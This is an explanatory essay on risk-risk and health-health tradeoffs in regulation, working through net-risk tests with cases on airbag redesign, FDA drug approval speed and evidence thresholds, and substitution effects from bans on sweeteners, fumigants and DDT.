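# Risk-risk and health-health tradeoffs in regulation, and what they teach about judging AI by its net effect on catastrophe

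## What a net-risk test counts

Risk-risk tradeoff analysis studies protective measures that reduce one danger but create or enlarge another. Chlorine in tap water kills disease-causing microbes but may itself cause cancer. Surgery can remove a tumour but cause a fatal infection. The field's central question is whether a regulator may judge an action that adds danger by its effect on total danger. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because some developers defend building systems they themselves call dangerous by arguing that this lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Regulators, courts and risk analysts have dealt with similar claims since the 1970s, in drug approval, chemical bans, vehicle safety, drinking water and nuclear power.

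### The terms

The *target risk* is the danger that a measure is meant to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is a danger that the measure itself creates or increases. Both terms come from John Graham, a risk analyst, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls them "regulated" and "ancillary" risks in *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996). An *ancillary benefit*, or co-benefit, is a reduction that the measure also brings about in some danger other than the target. Analysts have tended to leave these benefits out of their calculations.

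A net-risk test counts changes in target and countervailing risks. The analyst measures each change against a *baseline*, which is the state of the world without the action. It is easy to choose the wrong baseline. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) gives the example of workers who clean up a hazardous waste site. Some of them will die in accidents, but they would also have run some risk in other jobs, so the analyst should count only the difference between the two risks. For a worker who would otherwise have been roofing houses, that difference might be close to zero.

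A *net-risk test* judges an action by how it changes total risk, counting both the risks it lowers and the risks it raises. An *added-risk test* counts only the risks it raises. Wiener argues that we cannot judge whether a countervailing risk is acceptable by looking at it alone. A patient with a brain tumour may reasonably accept very dangerous surgery, while a patient with a headache may refuse a pill that causes mild nausea. By the same reasoning, he argues, even a high target risk may be worth tolerating if every available remedy is worse.

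### Wiener's rule and its rivals

Wiener's starting point is medicine, where "iatrogenic" means caused by care. The best treatment, on his account, is the one with the largest gap between expected gain and expected side effect, and the best regulation is the same thing on a larger scale. He writes the rule as

max(ΔTR − ΔCR)

where ΔTR is the size of the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR the size of the increase in countervailing risks. An invented example shows how this differs from the maxims people usually reach for. Suppose an agency has three ways to regulate a hazard.

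| Option | Deaths prevented (ΔTR) | Deaths caused (ΔCR) | Net deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Following "First, do no harm" means choosing option C, the only one with a ΔCR of zero, so 40 people die whom option B would have saved. Wiener calls the maxim overkill as a formal criterion. If every intervention has some side effect, none could satisfy it.

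An agency that ignores side effects selects option A. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended this approach in 1959, arguing that agencies cannot analyse everything and should not try. He thought each agency should pursue its own task and leave the neglected consequences to others, because every important interest has its "watchdog" somewhere in government. Wiener accepts that analysis is costly, but objects that many interests have no watchdog, especially those of a scattered public or of groups with little political voice. He argues that Lindblom's advice would let agencies do unlimited harm to those interests.

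All three options satisfy a third maxim, that a rule must do more good than harm, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Wiener treats it as a minimum. Even when a rule's benefit exceeds the harm from a side effect, that harm may make an alternative the better choice. It may also mean the rule is not worth its cost. If a rule has a benefit worth 80 units and a compliance cost of 75, a side effect that does 10 units of harm turns a net gain of 5 into a net loss of 5.

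This comparison assumes that both risks are measured in the same unit. The usual unit is expected deaths, the probability of each outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Sunstein recommends minimising net expected deaths, but only as a first approximation. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, unfairly distributed, especially dreaded or potentially catastrophic. He regards many of these concerns as reasonable, so a net-risk test needs to weight expected deaths to reflect them.

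### Two ways to sort the side effects

The economist Lester Lave explained "risk-risk" comparison in *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981). Rascoff and Revesz credit him as the first to do so in their 2002 law review article, *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*. One of Lave's examples was sodium nitrite, a food preservative that can cause cancer but also protects against botulism. A regulator who considers only the cancer risk will want to ban it.

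Graham and Wiener turned the idea into a general method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies. According to Esty's review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, the chapter on eating fish found that the cancer risk from contaminants was tiny compared with the likely reduction in heart disease. The chapter on drinking water found that cutting back chlorine would probably cause more harm through waterborne disease than it prevented by reducing cancer. Esty was convinced by the book's diagnosis but thought its main remedy, that policymakers should "treat the whole patient", was too abstract to be of much use.

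The book sorts countervailing risks into four categories, based on whether the new harm is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The category names below are Graham and Wiener's, and the examples come from across this literature.

| | Same type of harm | Different type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same population** | *Risk offset*: after a ban on cyclamates, sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, consumers turn to saccharin, which researchers also link to cancer | *Risk substitution*: a flame retardant in children's pyjamas protects them from burns and raises their risk of cancer |
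| **Different population** | *Risk transfer*: an airbag saves adults in car crashes and kills children in car crashes | *Risk transformation*: a waste-site cleanup spares neighbours from cancer and exposes workers to fatal accidents |

When the type of harm changes, the analyst must compare burns and tumours on a common scale. A different agency is often responsible for the new harm and may never hear of it. When the population changes, a fall in total harm can hide that some people are now worse off so that others can be safer.

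Rascoff and Revesz sort by cause instead, and they find four routes from a measure to its side effect.

A protective act can cause harm directly, as when workers tearing out old asbestos release fibres that would have stayed in the wall. It can also remove a protection that the hazard had been providing, as with sodium nitrite. Medical care is the largest example of direct harm. Wiener cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, in which care itself injured 3.7 percent of patients and 14 percent of those injuries were fatal, or roughly one death for every 200 hospital stays. This is a gross figure that does not subtract the patients whom the hospitals saved.

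A *substitution effect* is a countervailing risk that comes from whatever replaces the restricted product or activity. If safety rules make nuclear power expensive, utilities may burn more coal. The term refers to a cause, while Graham and Wiener's "risk substitution" refers to an outcome, so a substitution effect doesn't always result in risk substitution. For example, the switch from cyclamates to saccharin is a substitution effect that results in a risk offset.

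The lulling effect is one kind of *behavioural response*, a change in how people or firms act because a safety measure exists. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps led some parents to stop keeping medicines out of reach.

The remaining route is loss of income, because rules cost money and poorer people tend to die younger. *Health-health analysis* is the attempt to estimate those deaths. Wiener would keep it separate from analysis of the other routes, since a measure that cost nothing could still have side effects.

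The evidence tends to weaken as the causal chain lengthens. An investigator can examine a worker who has inhaled asbestos fibres, but needs a model to estimate what utilities, parents or taxpayers would have done without a rule. The reliability of that estimate depends on the quality of the model.

### The airbag case

The American airbag is one of the best-documented cases of a risk-risk tradeoff. Wiener quotes figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, showing that by the beginning of 1997 driver airbags had saved about 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, and passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children.

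The deaths resulted from how forcefully the bags inflated. The federal standard required a car to protect an unbelted adult-sized dummy in a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier. A bag had to fill very fast to do that, and some designs came out with great force over the first two or three inches. The bag cushioned an adult who was sitting well back. But an infant in a rear-facing seat had its head almost against the dashboard, and an older child without a belt slid forward when the driver braked. The bag then struck the child's head or neck, often in a minor collision that left the other people in the car unhurt.

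The driver's side easily passes the net-risk test, with 1,500 − 19 = 1,481 net lives saved, or about 79 saved for each one lost. The passenger side also passes, with 164 − 32 = 132 net lives saved, or about five saved for each one lost. (In a notice that counted 31 child deaths, NHTSA put the passenger figure as low as 133.) An added-risk test would count only the 51 deaths across both sides.

The 164 people in the passenger total were all aged 13 or over, and NHTSA did not know whether passenger airbags had saved any younger children. A later NHTSA report, *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), notes that the early bags significantly raised the overall risk of death for front-seat passengers aged 12 and under. Of 351 such children who died in frontal crashes in seats with first-generation airbags, the bag had killed 146 in crashes they would otherwise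 have survived. For drivers, the corresponding figure was 78 out of 29,361.

The two columns also rest on different kinds of evidence. NHTSA's crash investigators examined and confirmed each of the deaths. The number of lives saved is a statistical estimate of how many more people would have died in the same crashes without an air bag, so the individuals who were saved can't be identified.

Wiener uses the case to explain the *risk protection frontier*, a diagram that he and Graham had borrowed from economics. One axis shows protection against the target risk (adults dying in crashes), and the other shows protection against the countervailing risk (children being killed by the airbag). The frontier is a curve joining the best combinations that current technology and resources allow. At point A, powerful bags protect adults well but give children little protection. "Depowering" the bags moves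 along the curve to point B, where fewer children die but more adults do. A "smart" airbag that adjusted itself to the person in the seat would reach point C, on a new curve further out, where both groups are safer. Graham and Wiener use the term *risk-superior* for an option like this, which lowers the target risk and the countervailing risk together.

NHTSA first chose point B as a stopgap. Its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, issued in March 1997, let manufacturers replace the barrier crash for unbelted dummies with a gentler sled test, which weaker bags could pass. The agency knew that unbelted adults might die as a result, but said it would accept the change "even if the net effect were negative". It argued that a safety device should not kill people in crashes that would otherwise have done them no serious harm, and that young children depend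 on others' judgement, while the adults at risk could protect themselves by fastening a belt. It also warned that if airbags went on killing children, the public might reject them altogether, and the lives they would have saved later would be lost.

Only the argument about public acceptance is a net-risk argument, applied over a longer period. The other two are based on weighting deaths differently depending on who dies and how, so they can't be derived from a count of deaths alone.

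Critics replied that the agency had framed the choice badly. The Center for Auto Safety and a coalition of parents suggested making the bag trigger only at a higher crash speed, and the parents also wanted an on-off switch. The parents thought these steps could spare the children without sacrificing adults, which in Wiener's terms meant that a risk-superior option already existed. NHTSA answered that its standard already allowed manufacturers to raise the threshold or use inflators with two levels of force, but that depowering was quicker for many models. It set the depowering rule to expire in September 2001 so that better designs would take over.

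The disputed tradeoff then largely failed to appear. The agency had expected depowering to prevent 44 percent of airbag deaths among children aged 1 to 12, and to raise deaths among unbelted adults by between almost nothing and 16 percent. Kahane compared cars certified under the sled test with older designs on the road in the same years, 1998 to 2003, so that the result could not be explained by more children riding in the back seat over time. The rate at which airbags killed children in low-speed crashes was 83 percent lower in the newer cars. For drivers and for passengers aged 13 and over, the overall risk of death in frontal crashes did not change significantly.

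So the redesigned bag ended up much nearer to C than to B. One likely reason is that manufacturers not only removed propellant but also changed the size, folding and position of many bags, and the type of inflator. Another is that the original bags were designed to pass a test based on an unbelted adult, at a time when more and more adults wore belts, so they may never have been on the frontier. On either explanation, the curve that implied a tradeoff between children's lives and adults' lives was an engineering forecast that proved too pessimistic.

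The agency later wrote point C into law. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) required future airbags both to pose less risk to small women and young children and to improve frontal protection for all occupants. Parents added a second risk-superior option by moving children to the back seat, as Wiener notes in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020). In crash records from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010).

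The running totals show the effect. NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* gives the figures for late 1997, and the 2010 review gives those for 2008.

| Count up to | Lives saved (estimate) | Deaths caused | Saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | 1,664 | 51 | 33 |
| February 1997 | 1,828 | 61 | 30 |
| November 1997 | 2,620 | 87 | 30 |
| 2008 | 27,022 | more than 290 | about 90 |

Nearly 90 percent of the deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had not confirmed any child killed by an airbag in a car of model year 2004 or later, and it stopped publishing regular counts. The benefits kept growing, and NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 people in 2017. Airbags do more good than harm in every row of the table, so a regulator who required only a net benefit would have had no reason to redesign them.

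## Drug approval: deaths from delay and deaths from haste

NHTSA could count the children killed by airbags because investigators examined each crash. A drug regulator's deaths are harder to count, since some of the people who die because of its decisions never receive the drug. The regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or withhold one that would have saved lives. Statisticians call approving a drug that does not work a *Type I error* and rejecting one that does a *Type II error*. For a given amount of evidence, a regulator can make either error rarer only by making the other more common.

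Suppose a new drug cuts a disease's death rate from 10 percent to 8 percent. While the regulator deliberates, two of every hundred patients die whom the drug would have saved, but nobody can say which two, because eight would have died anyway. Their families see an ordinary death from a known disease. A patient injured by an approved drug, by contrast, has a prescription, a doctor who can report the injury, and perhaps a lawyer. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore expect more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

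The harm from delay is sometimes visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against slow approvals, speaking as people whom the delay was killing. Some harms of approved drugs, meanwhile, are hard to see. Doctors noticed the damage from the sedative thalidomide because the limb defects it caused in babies were otherwise so rare. But a painkiller that causes extra heart attacks in older people adds to one of the most common causes of death, so finding the extra cases takes a statistical comparison.

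### The 1962 amendments and the drug lag

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under existing law, but the scandal in Europe helped push the Kefauver-Harris amendments through Congress in 1962. Until then, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the agency control over clinical testing.

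Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the amendments. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula never sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To check whether something else explained the fall, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States had introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Critics came to call this gap the "drug lag".

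Losing 25 new drugs a year would be a gain if the drugs were worthless, so Peltzman estimated their value to buyers. He used *consumer surplus*, the amount by which a product's value to its buyers exceeds its price. The new drugs introduced in a single year yielded a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the amendments and $9.9 million a year afterwards. The difference, $42 million a year for as long as the missing drugs would have stayed in use, has a present value of $420 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

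He then subtracted the money the law saved people from spending on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors and patients would find out within four years whether a drug worked, and would stop buying it if it didn't. Demand for the pre-1962 drugs hardly fell over four years, so he inferred that little of the spending on them had been wasted. After this correction the net loss was between $330 million and $400 million a year, roughly what a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions would have cost.

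The best evidence he had against his own conclusion came from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. From these, he could class 8 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. Even so, his deliberately high estimate of the cost of the waste was about a third of the surplus in both periods. He concluded that the law had worked much like an arbitrary quota, reducing the number of good and bad drugs alike.

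The weak point is assuming that users learn from experience. Many illnesses clear up without treatment, and no patient can tell whether a pill has lowered a small risk of death. If buyers can't learn, steady demand doesn't show that a drug works. The thalidomide scandal may also have made manufacturers more cautious regardless of the law, and the model uses only 15 annual observations. Peltzman warned against taking the figures too literally. He also left drug safety out of the article, so it gives no estimate of how many disasters the amendments prevented.

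That omission limits what the study can support. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, cites the study as evidence that the FDA "kills and harms, on net", along with comparisons between countries and between approved and unapproved uses of the same drugs. But Peltzman's article measured money, and its figures could have included deaths from delay or deaths from haste, but not both.

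### Faster review under user fees

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug approval. Under the Act, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency commits to deadlines. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates both the gains and the losses from earlier access to drugs. Using data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals, it values earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion for patients and manufacturers together, equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. Its "extreme upper bound" on the losses is about 56,000 years of life. This bound attributes every later safety withdrawal to the Act and assumes that the withdrawn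 drugs helped nobody. Even the lowest estimate of years saved is 2.5 times the upper bound on years lost.

A related estimate by Philipson and Sun has a smaller margin. They put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest cost, the net benefit is only $1.4 billion.

The 2008 calculation infers both the years of life gained and the years lost, rather than observing who lived and who died. It converts money into years gained and estimates years lost from injury reports that reach the FDA. Companies must pass on the reports they receive, but doctors and patients don't have to report injuries, and most injuries go unreported. This underreporting matters most for Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until it withdrew the drug in 2004. The reports yielded an estimate of 1,349 deaths.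 The FDA epidemiologist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared patients' records at a large Californian health insurer. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, 44 percent of them fatal.

The low end of that range implies 38,720 deaths. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 years of life. That is eleven times their upper bound for all withdrawn drugs and twice their highest estimate of the gains from faster review. An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. If it would have, the losses from this one widely prescribed drug are enough to turn the net gain from faster review into a net loss.

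In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. As KFF Health News reported, the last-minute approvals were more likely to run into safety problems. In the first published estimate, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the final two months before the deadline. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Haste may not explain the difference, since difficult applications take longer and the drugs still under review near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with.

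Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals pile up before deadlines, and that these approvals lead to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, contested the analysis. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at informal deadlines and found that approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. Difficult applications are a weaker explanation for this pattern, because they have no obvious reason to be ready for approval just before a holiday.

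Carpenter's findings and Philipson's can both be true, because faster review could cause more withdrawals and still save lives overall. Carpenter counted only the harms associated with haste, as an added-risk test does, while Philipson weighed them against the benefits of speed. The two camps disagree mainly about the size of the harm, and estimates for Vioxx alone differ by a factor of nearly thirty. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* remarks that the evidence about the FDA's own policies is too poor to win approval for a drug.

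If deadlines do cause the problem, giving reviewers a few more weeks on hard cases may remove some of the danger while keeping most of the time saved since 1991.

### How strict the evidence should be

To be approved, a drug usually has to beat a placebo or an existing treatment in a trial by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. The standard threshold gives a drug with no effect a 2.5 percent chance of approval. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, concluded that the threshold should be far looser for pancreatic cancer, at 23.9 to 27.8 percent, and tighter for prostate cancer, at 1.2 to 1.5 percent.

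They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost to patients. In simplified form, that cost is

P(ineffective) × α × C₁ + P(effective) × β × C₂ + harm during the trial

where α is the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work and β the chance of rejecting one that does. C₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects, and C₂ is the harm from denying patients an effective one. The last term counts trial patients who receive a useless drug, as well as everyone who waits longer because the trial is bigger.

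An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) shows where the numbers come from. They took the severity of each disease from American data on deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, medical side effects 0.07 and prostate cancer 0.05. On this scale, missing out on an effective drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

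| Disease | Severity | Best threshold (α) | Patients per trial arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Of the 25 diseases studied, the usual 2.5 percent significance threshold was too strict for 20 and too lax for 5. All but one of the best trial designs would miss an effective drug less than 2 percent of the time, whereas trial designers commonly accept a miss rate of about 20 percent.

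These results complicate Peltzman's verdict, because a single average for the whole drug market can hide too much caution about one disease and too much haste about another. They also depend on strong assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave every drug a 50 percent chance of working, in which case about 22 percent of drugs approved under the pancreatic cancer threshold would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked and the regulator kept the same threshold, the share would be about 72 percent. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used one side-effect score for all diseases, although many cancer drugs are far more toxic than drugs for milder conditions, and assumed that approved drugs are never withdrawn.

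### What a mistake costs when it can be undone

An invented case shows why withdrawal matters. A drug has a 0.3 chance of saving 2,000 lives a year and a 0.7 chance of killing 500 people a year. A one-year trial will settle which. The regulator can approve the drug now, while the trial runs, or wait for the result.

The baseline is waiting. If the drug is good, patients will have it after a year in either case, so approving now gains one year of benefit, or 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 expected lives. If the drug is bad, waiting means that nobody outside the trial ever takes it. Approving now exposes patients during the trial year and then for however long it takes to get the drug off the market. Call that extra time L, in years. The expected gain from approving now is

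600 − 350(1 + L)

where 350 is 0.7 × 500, the expected deaths for each year of exposure.

| Extra years to withdraw a bad drug (L) | Expected lives gained by approving now |
|---|---|
| 0 | +250 |
| 0.5 | +75 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 |
| 4 | −1,150 |

This is a *break-even analysis*, which finds the value of an unknown quantity at which the choice between two options changes. The regulator only needs to know whether L is likely to be more or less than about eight and a half months. Even though the drug is more likely to kill than to save, approving it immediately is the better choice if the regulator can reverse the decision quickly enough. The break-even point also depends on the probability that the drug is good. At a probability of 0.5, it rises to three years. At 0.2, early approval gains nothing even with instant withdrawal.

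L can be large in practice. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among Vioxx users than among users of another painkiller, and Merck withdrew the drug four years later. *Postmarket drug safety-related actions* followed 560 new therapies for a median of 12 years. In that time, 130 of them were withdrawn, were given a serious warning or were the subject of an FDA safety communication. For 39 of those 130, or 30 percent, the first such action came more than five years after approval.

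Approval can also delay the discovery itself. Patients who can get a drug from a pharmacy have little reason to join a trial that may give them a placebo. If the trial then takes two years instead of one, the extra year of exposure adds to L, just as a slow withdrawal would.

Waiting isn't always reversible either. The calculation assumes that somebody will pay for the trial. If the requirement leads the company to abandon the drug, an expected 600 lives are lost in every later year as well. Many of Peltzman's missing drugs would belong in this category, since companies never developed them.

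### Ways to approve a drug provisionally

Regulators have tried to give patients earlier access to drugs while still requiring evidence that they work. The FDA introduced *accelerated approval* in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. A company can win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. It must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the published descriptions of this and similar programmes mention no change in the statistical threshold, α, so the programmes speed up access without adjusting α to the severity of the disease.

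The power to withdraw a drug is only useful if the agency can exercise it promptly. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. To shorten these delays, Congress passed a law in 2022 that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and that simplifies withdrawal.

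*Expanded access* lets seriously ill patients take an experimental drug outside a trial when they have no satisfactory alternative. This sacrifices little evidence when only a few patients are involved, but can sacrifice a great deal on a large scale. In 2020 an American programme gave blood plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients to roughly 100,000 people in hospital. It had no control group, so doctors could not tell how many would have recovered without the plasma. Britain's RECOVERY trial randomised about 11,500 patients and found that the plasma did not reduce deaths.

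In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it may be effective and its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This *emergency use authorisation* can be granted and revoked quickly. The agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 in March 2020 on limited evidence and revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after trial data suggested it did not work.

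The case for authorising the first COVID-19 vaccine early was much stronger. By the time it was authorised in December 2020, a trial with more than 40,000 participants had followed half of them for at least two months after their second dose. Full approval came eight months later. With thousands of Americans dying every day, the benefit of starting vaccination months earlier far outweighed the remaining uncertainty, although some rare harms fell mainly on particular groups, such as young men. The benefit of a vaccine against an attack that may never come would have been less certain.

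### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious recent attempt to shorten reviews, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, began in June 2025 and aimed to cut them from 10–12 months to 1–2 months (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than normal. The standards of safety and effectiveness stayed the same.

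A drug could qualify for a voucher by meeting a large unmet medical need, being affordable or being made in the United States. Only the first criterion has much to do with how many people die while they wait. Critics also suspected favouritism towards companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands on prices. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, the programme's sponsor, left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department insists that it continues. One voucher drug, daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, won approval about as fast as existing programmes allow for breakthrough cancer treatments.

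The time saved is known for some drugs, but its effect on health is not. Every voucher approval is less than 18 months old, too recent for many safety problems to have appeared.

Other changes affect the standard of evidence more directly. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's description of that prior knowledge as information from before the study, rather than as subjective belief. A trial designed this way could replace the assumption of even odds with evidence about the particular drug. Jensen (2026) reports in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* that the agency also announced a plan in October 2026 to review rare disease drugs more flexibly.

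The FDA had also begun to publish the letters it sends when it turns down a drug. Outsiders can use them to see which treatments patients are not getting, and why. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the agency came under pressure in 2026 to pause publication.

The agency is making these changes while short of staff. Bilodeau traces the shortage to a mass departure in 2025 (*The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the FDA was again under an acting commissioner (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026). A shortage of reviewers lengthens the wait for good drugs, and if it extends to the staff who monitor drugs after approval, bad drugs will also take longer to catch.

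## Bans and what replaces the banned thing

When a regulator bans a product, the need it met remains. Food companies still want to sweeten drinks without sugar, and millers still need to control weevils in their grain, so they turn to something else. The danger from the replacement, called the substitution effect, can cancel some or all of the ban's benefit, or even outweigh it.

### The calculation

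The net effect of a ban, in lives saved per year, is

B − sR − L

where B is the number of deaths the banned product causes. R is the number the replacement would cause if it took over all of the banned product's use, and s is the share it actually takes over. L is the number of deaths that the banned product used to prevent and that nothing now prevents.

Each year, a hypothetical insulating material causes fatal cancer in 100 workers but prevents 20 deaths in house fires because it resists fire. If the government bans it, some builders will switch to a cheap foam that would kill 160 people a year if every builder used it. The rest will choose a third material that harms nobody. Neither alternative resists fire.

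| Share taken over by the foam (s) | Deaths removed (B) | Deaths from the foam (sR) | Protection lost (L) | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 20 | +80 |
| 25% | 100 | 40 | 20 | +40 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 75% | 100 | 120 | 20 | −40 |
| 100% | 100 | 160 | 20 | −80 |

The break-even share is (B − L)/R, which here is 80/160, or half. If the foam would kill only 70 people in full use, the ban would save at least 10 lives whatever builders did, so the regulator would not need to forecast their choices.

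If leaving the banned thing's job undone would harm no one, a ban can raise total risk only if the replacement is more dangerous than the original for the same job. But when leaving the job undone would do a lot of harm, even a harmless replacement can leave people worse off if it doesn't work as well.

The terms are rarely equally well known. A regulator usually bans a product because researchers have studied it for years. The replacement is often newer or less widely used, so R may look small only because few people have investigated it.

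### Sweeteners, fumigants, DDT and plastics

In 1969 the US government moved to ban cyclamate sweeteners from food after 8 of 240 rats fed very high doses of a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. The experiment couldn't show which sweetener caused the tumours. Manufacturers turned to saccharin alone. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed saccharin, the FDA proposed to ban that too. Saccharin was then the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, and diabetics and dieters objected that they would have to go back to sugar. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead.

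Later research removed much of the reason to worry about either sweetener. Scientists traced the saccharin tumours to a mechanism specific to rats, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000. Reviews in the 1980s concluded that cyclamate probably doesn't cause cancer by itself, though the American ban remains. Canada had made the opposite choice, restricting saccharin and keeping cyclamate as a table sweetener. Both governments were probably choosing between two risks close to zero, so the example shows how a substitution effect can arise, but not that it killed anyone.

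Ethylene dibromide (EDB) was a fumigant that killed insects in stored grain and worms in soil. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended its main uses in 1983 and 1984 because it caused cancer in animals and had turned up in groundwater and food. Bruce Ames, Renae Magaw and Lois Gold argued in *Science* in 1987 that the residues in food were a trivial hazard. They ranked hazards by comparing human doses with the doses that give rodents cancer. On that scale, the aflatoxin in one peanut butter sandwich scored about 75 times as high as a day's EDB residues. Aflatoxin comes from mould, which gets into grain more easily after insects damage it.

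That comparison matters most if grain goes unfumigated, but in practice users had other fumigants, such as phosphine and methyl bromide. Phosphine is highly poisonous when inhaled. Methyl bromide is also poisonous, and in 1992 governments added it to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Food residues were only part of B, since workers who applied EDB received far higher doses than people who ate bread.

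In South Africa, the main concern was the loss of protection against malaria. The country's malaria programme had sprayed DDT on the inside walls of houses for decades. In 1996 it switched to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide, partly because DDT persisted in the environment and in breast milk, and partly because residents disliked the stains it left. Reported malaria cases rose from about 8,800 in 1995 to 27,000 in 1996 and 64,000 in 2000. The programme brought DDT back in 2000, and cases fell to about 26,500 in 2001.

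The best evidence that the switch contributed comes from the mosquitoes. *Anopheles funestus*, a species that spraying had driven out of the country, reappeared inside sprayed houses. Keith Hargreaves and colleagues reported in 2000 that these mosquitoes survived pyrethroids but died when exposed to DDT. The pyrethroids that had fully replaced DDT therefore gave only part of its protection.

The number of extra cases caused by the switch is harder to estimate. The first jump came in the year of the switch, after heavy rain, so other causes probably explain most of it. Floods followed in early 2000, and people were regularly crossing the border with Mozambique, where malaria was much more common. The parasite had also become resistant to the standard drug. KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province, introduced a far more effective drug in early 2001, and a joint programme had begun spraying houses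 in southern Mozambique a few months earlier. Because three remedies arrived within about a year, their separate effects can't be determined from the national totals.

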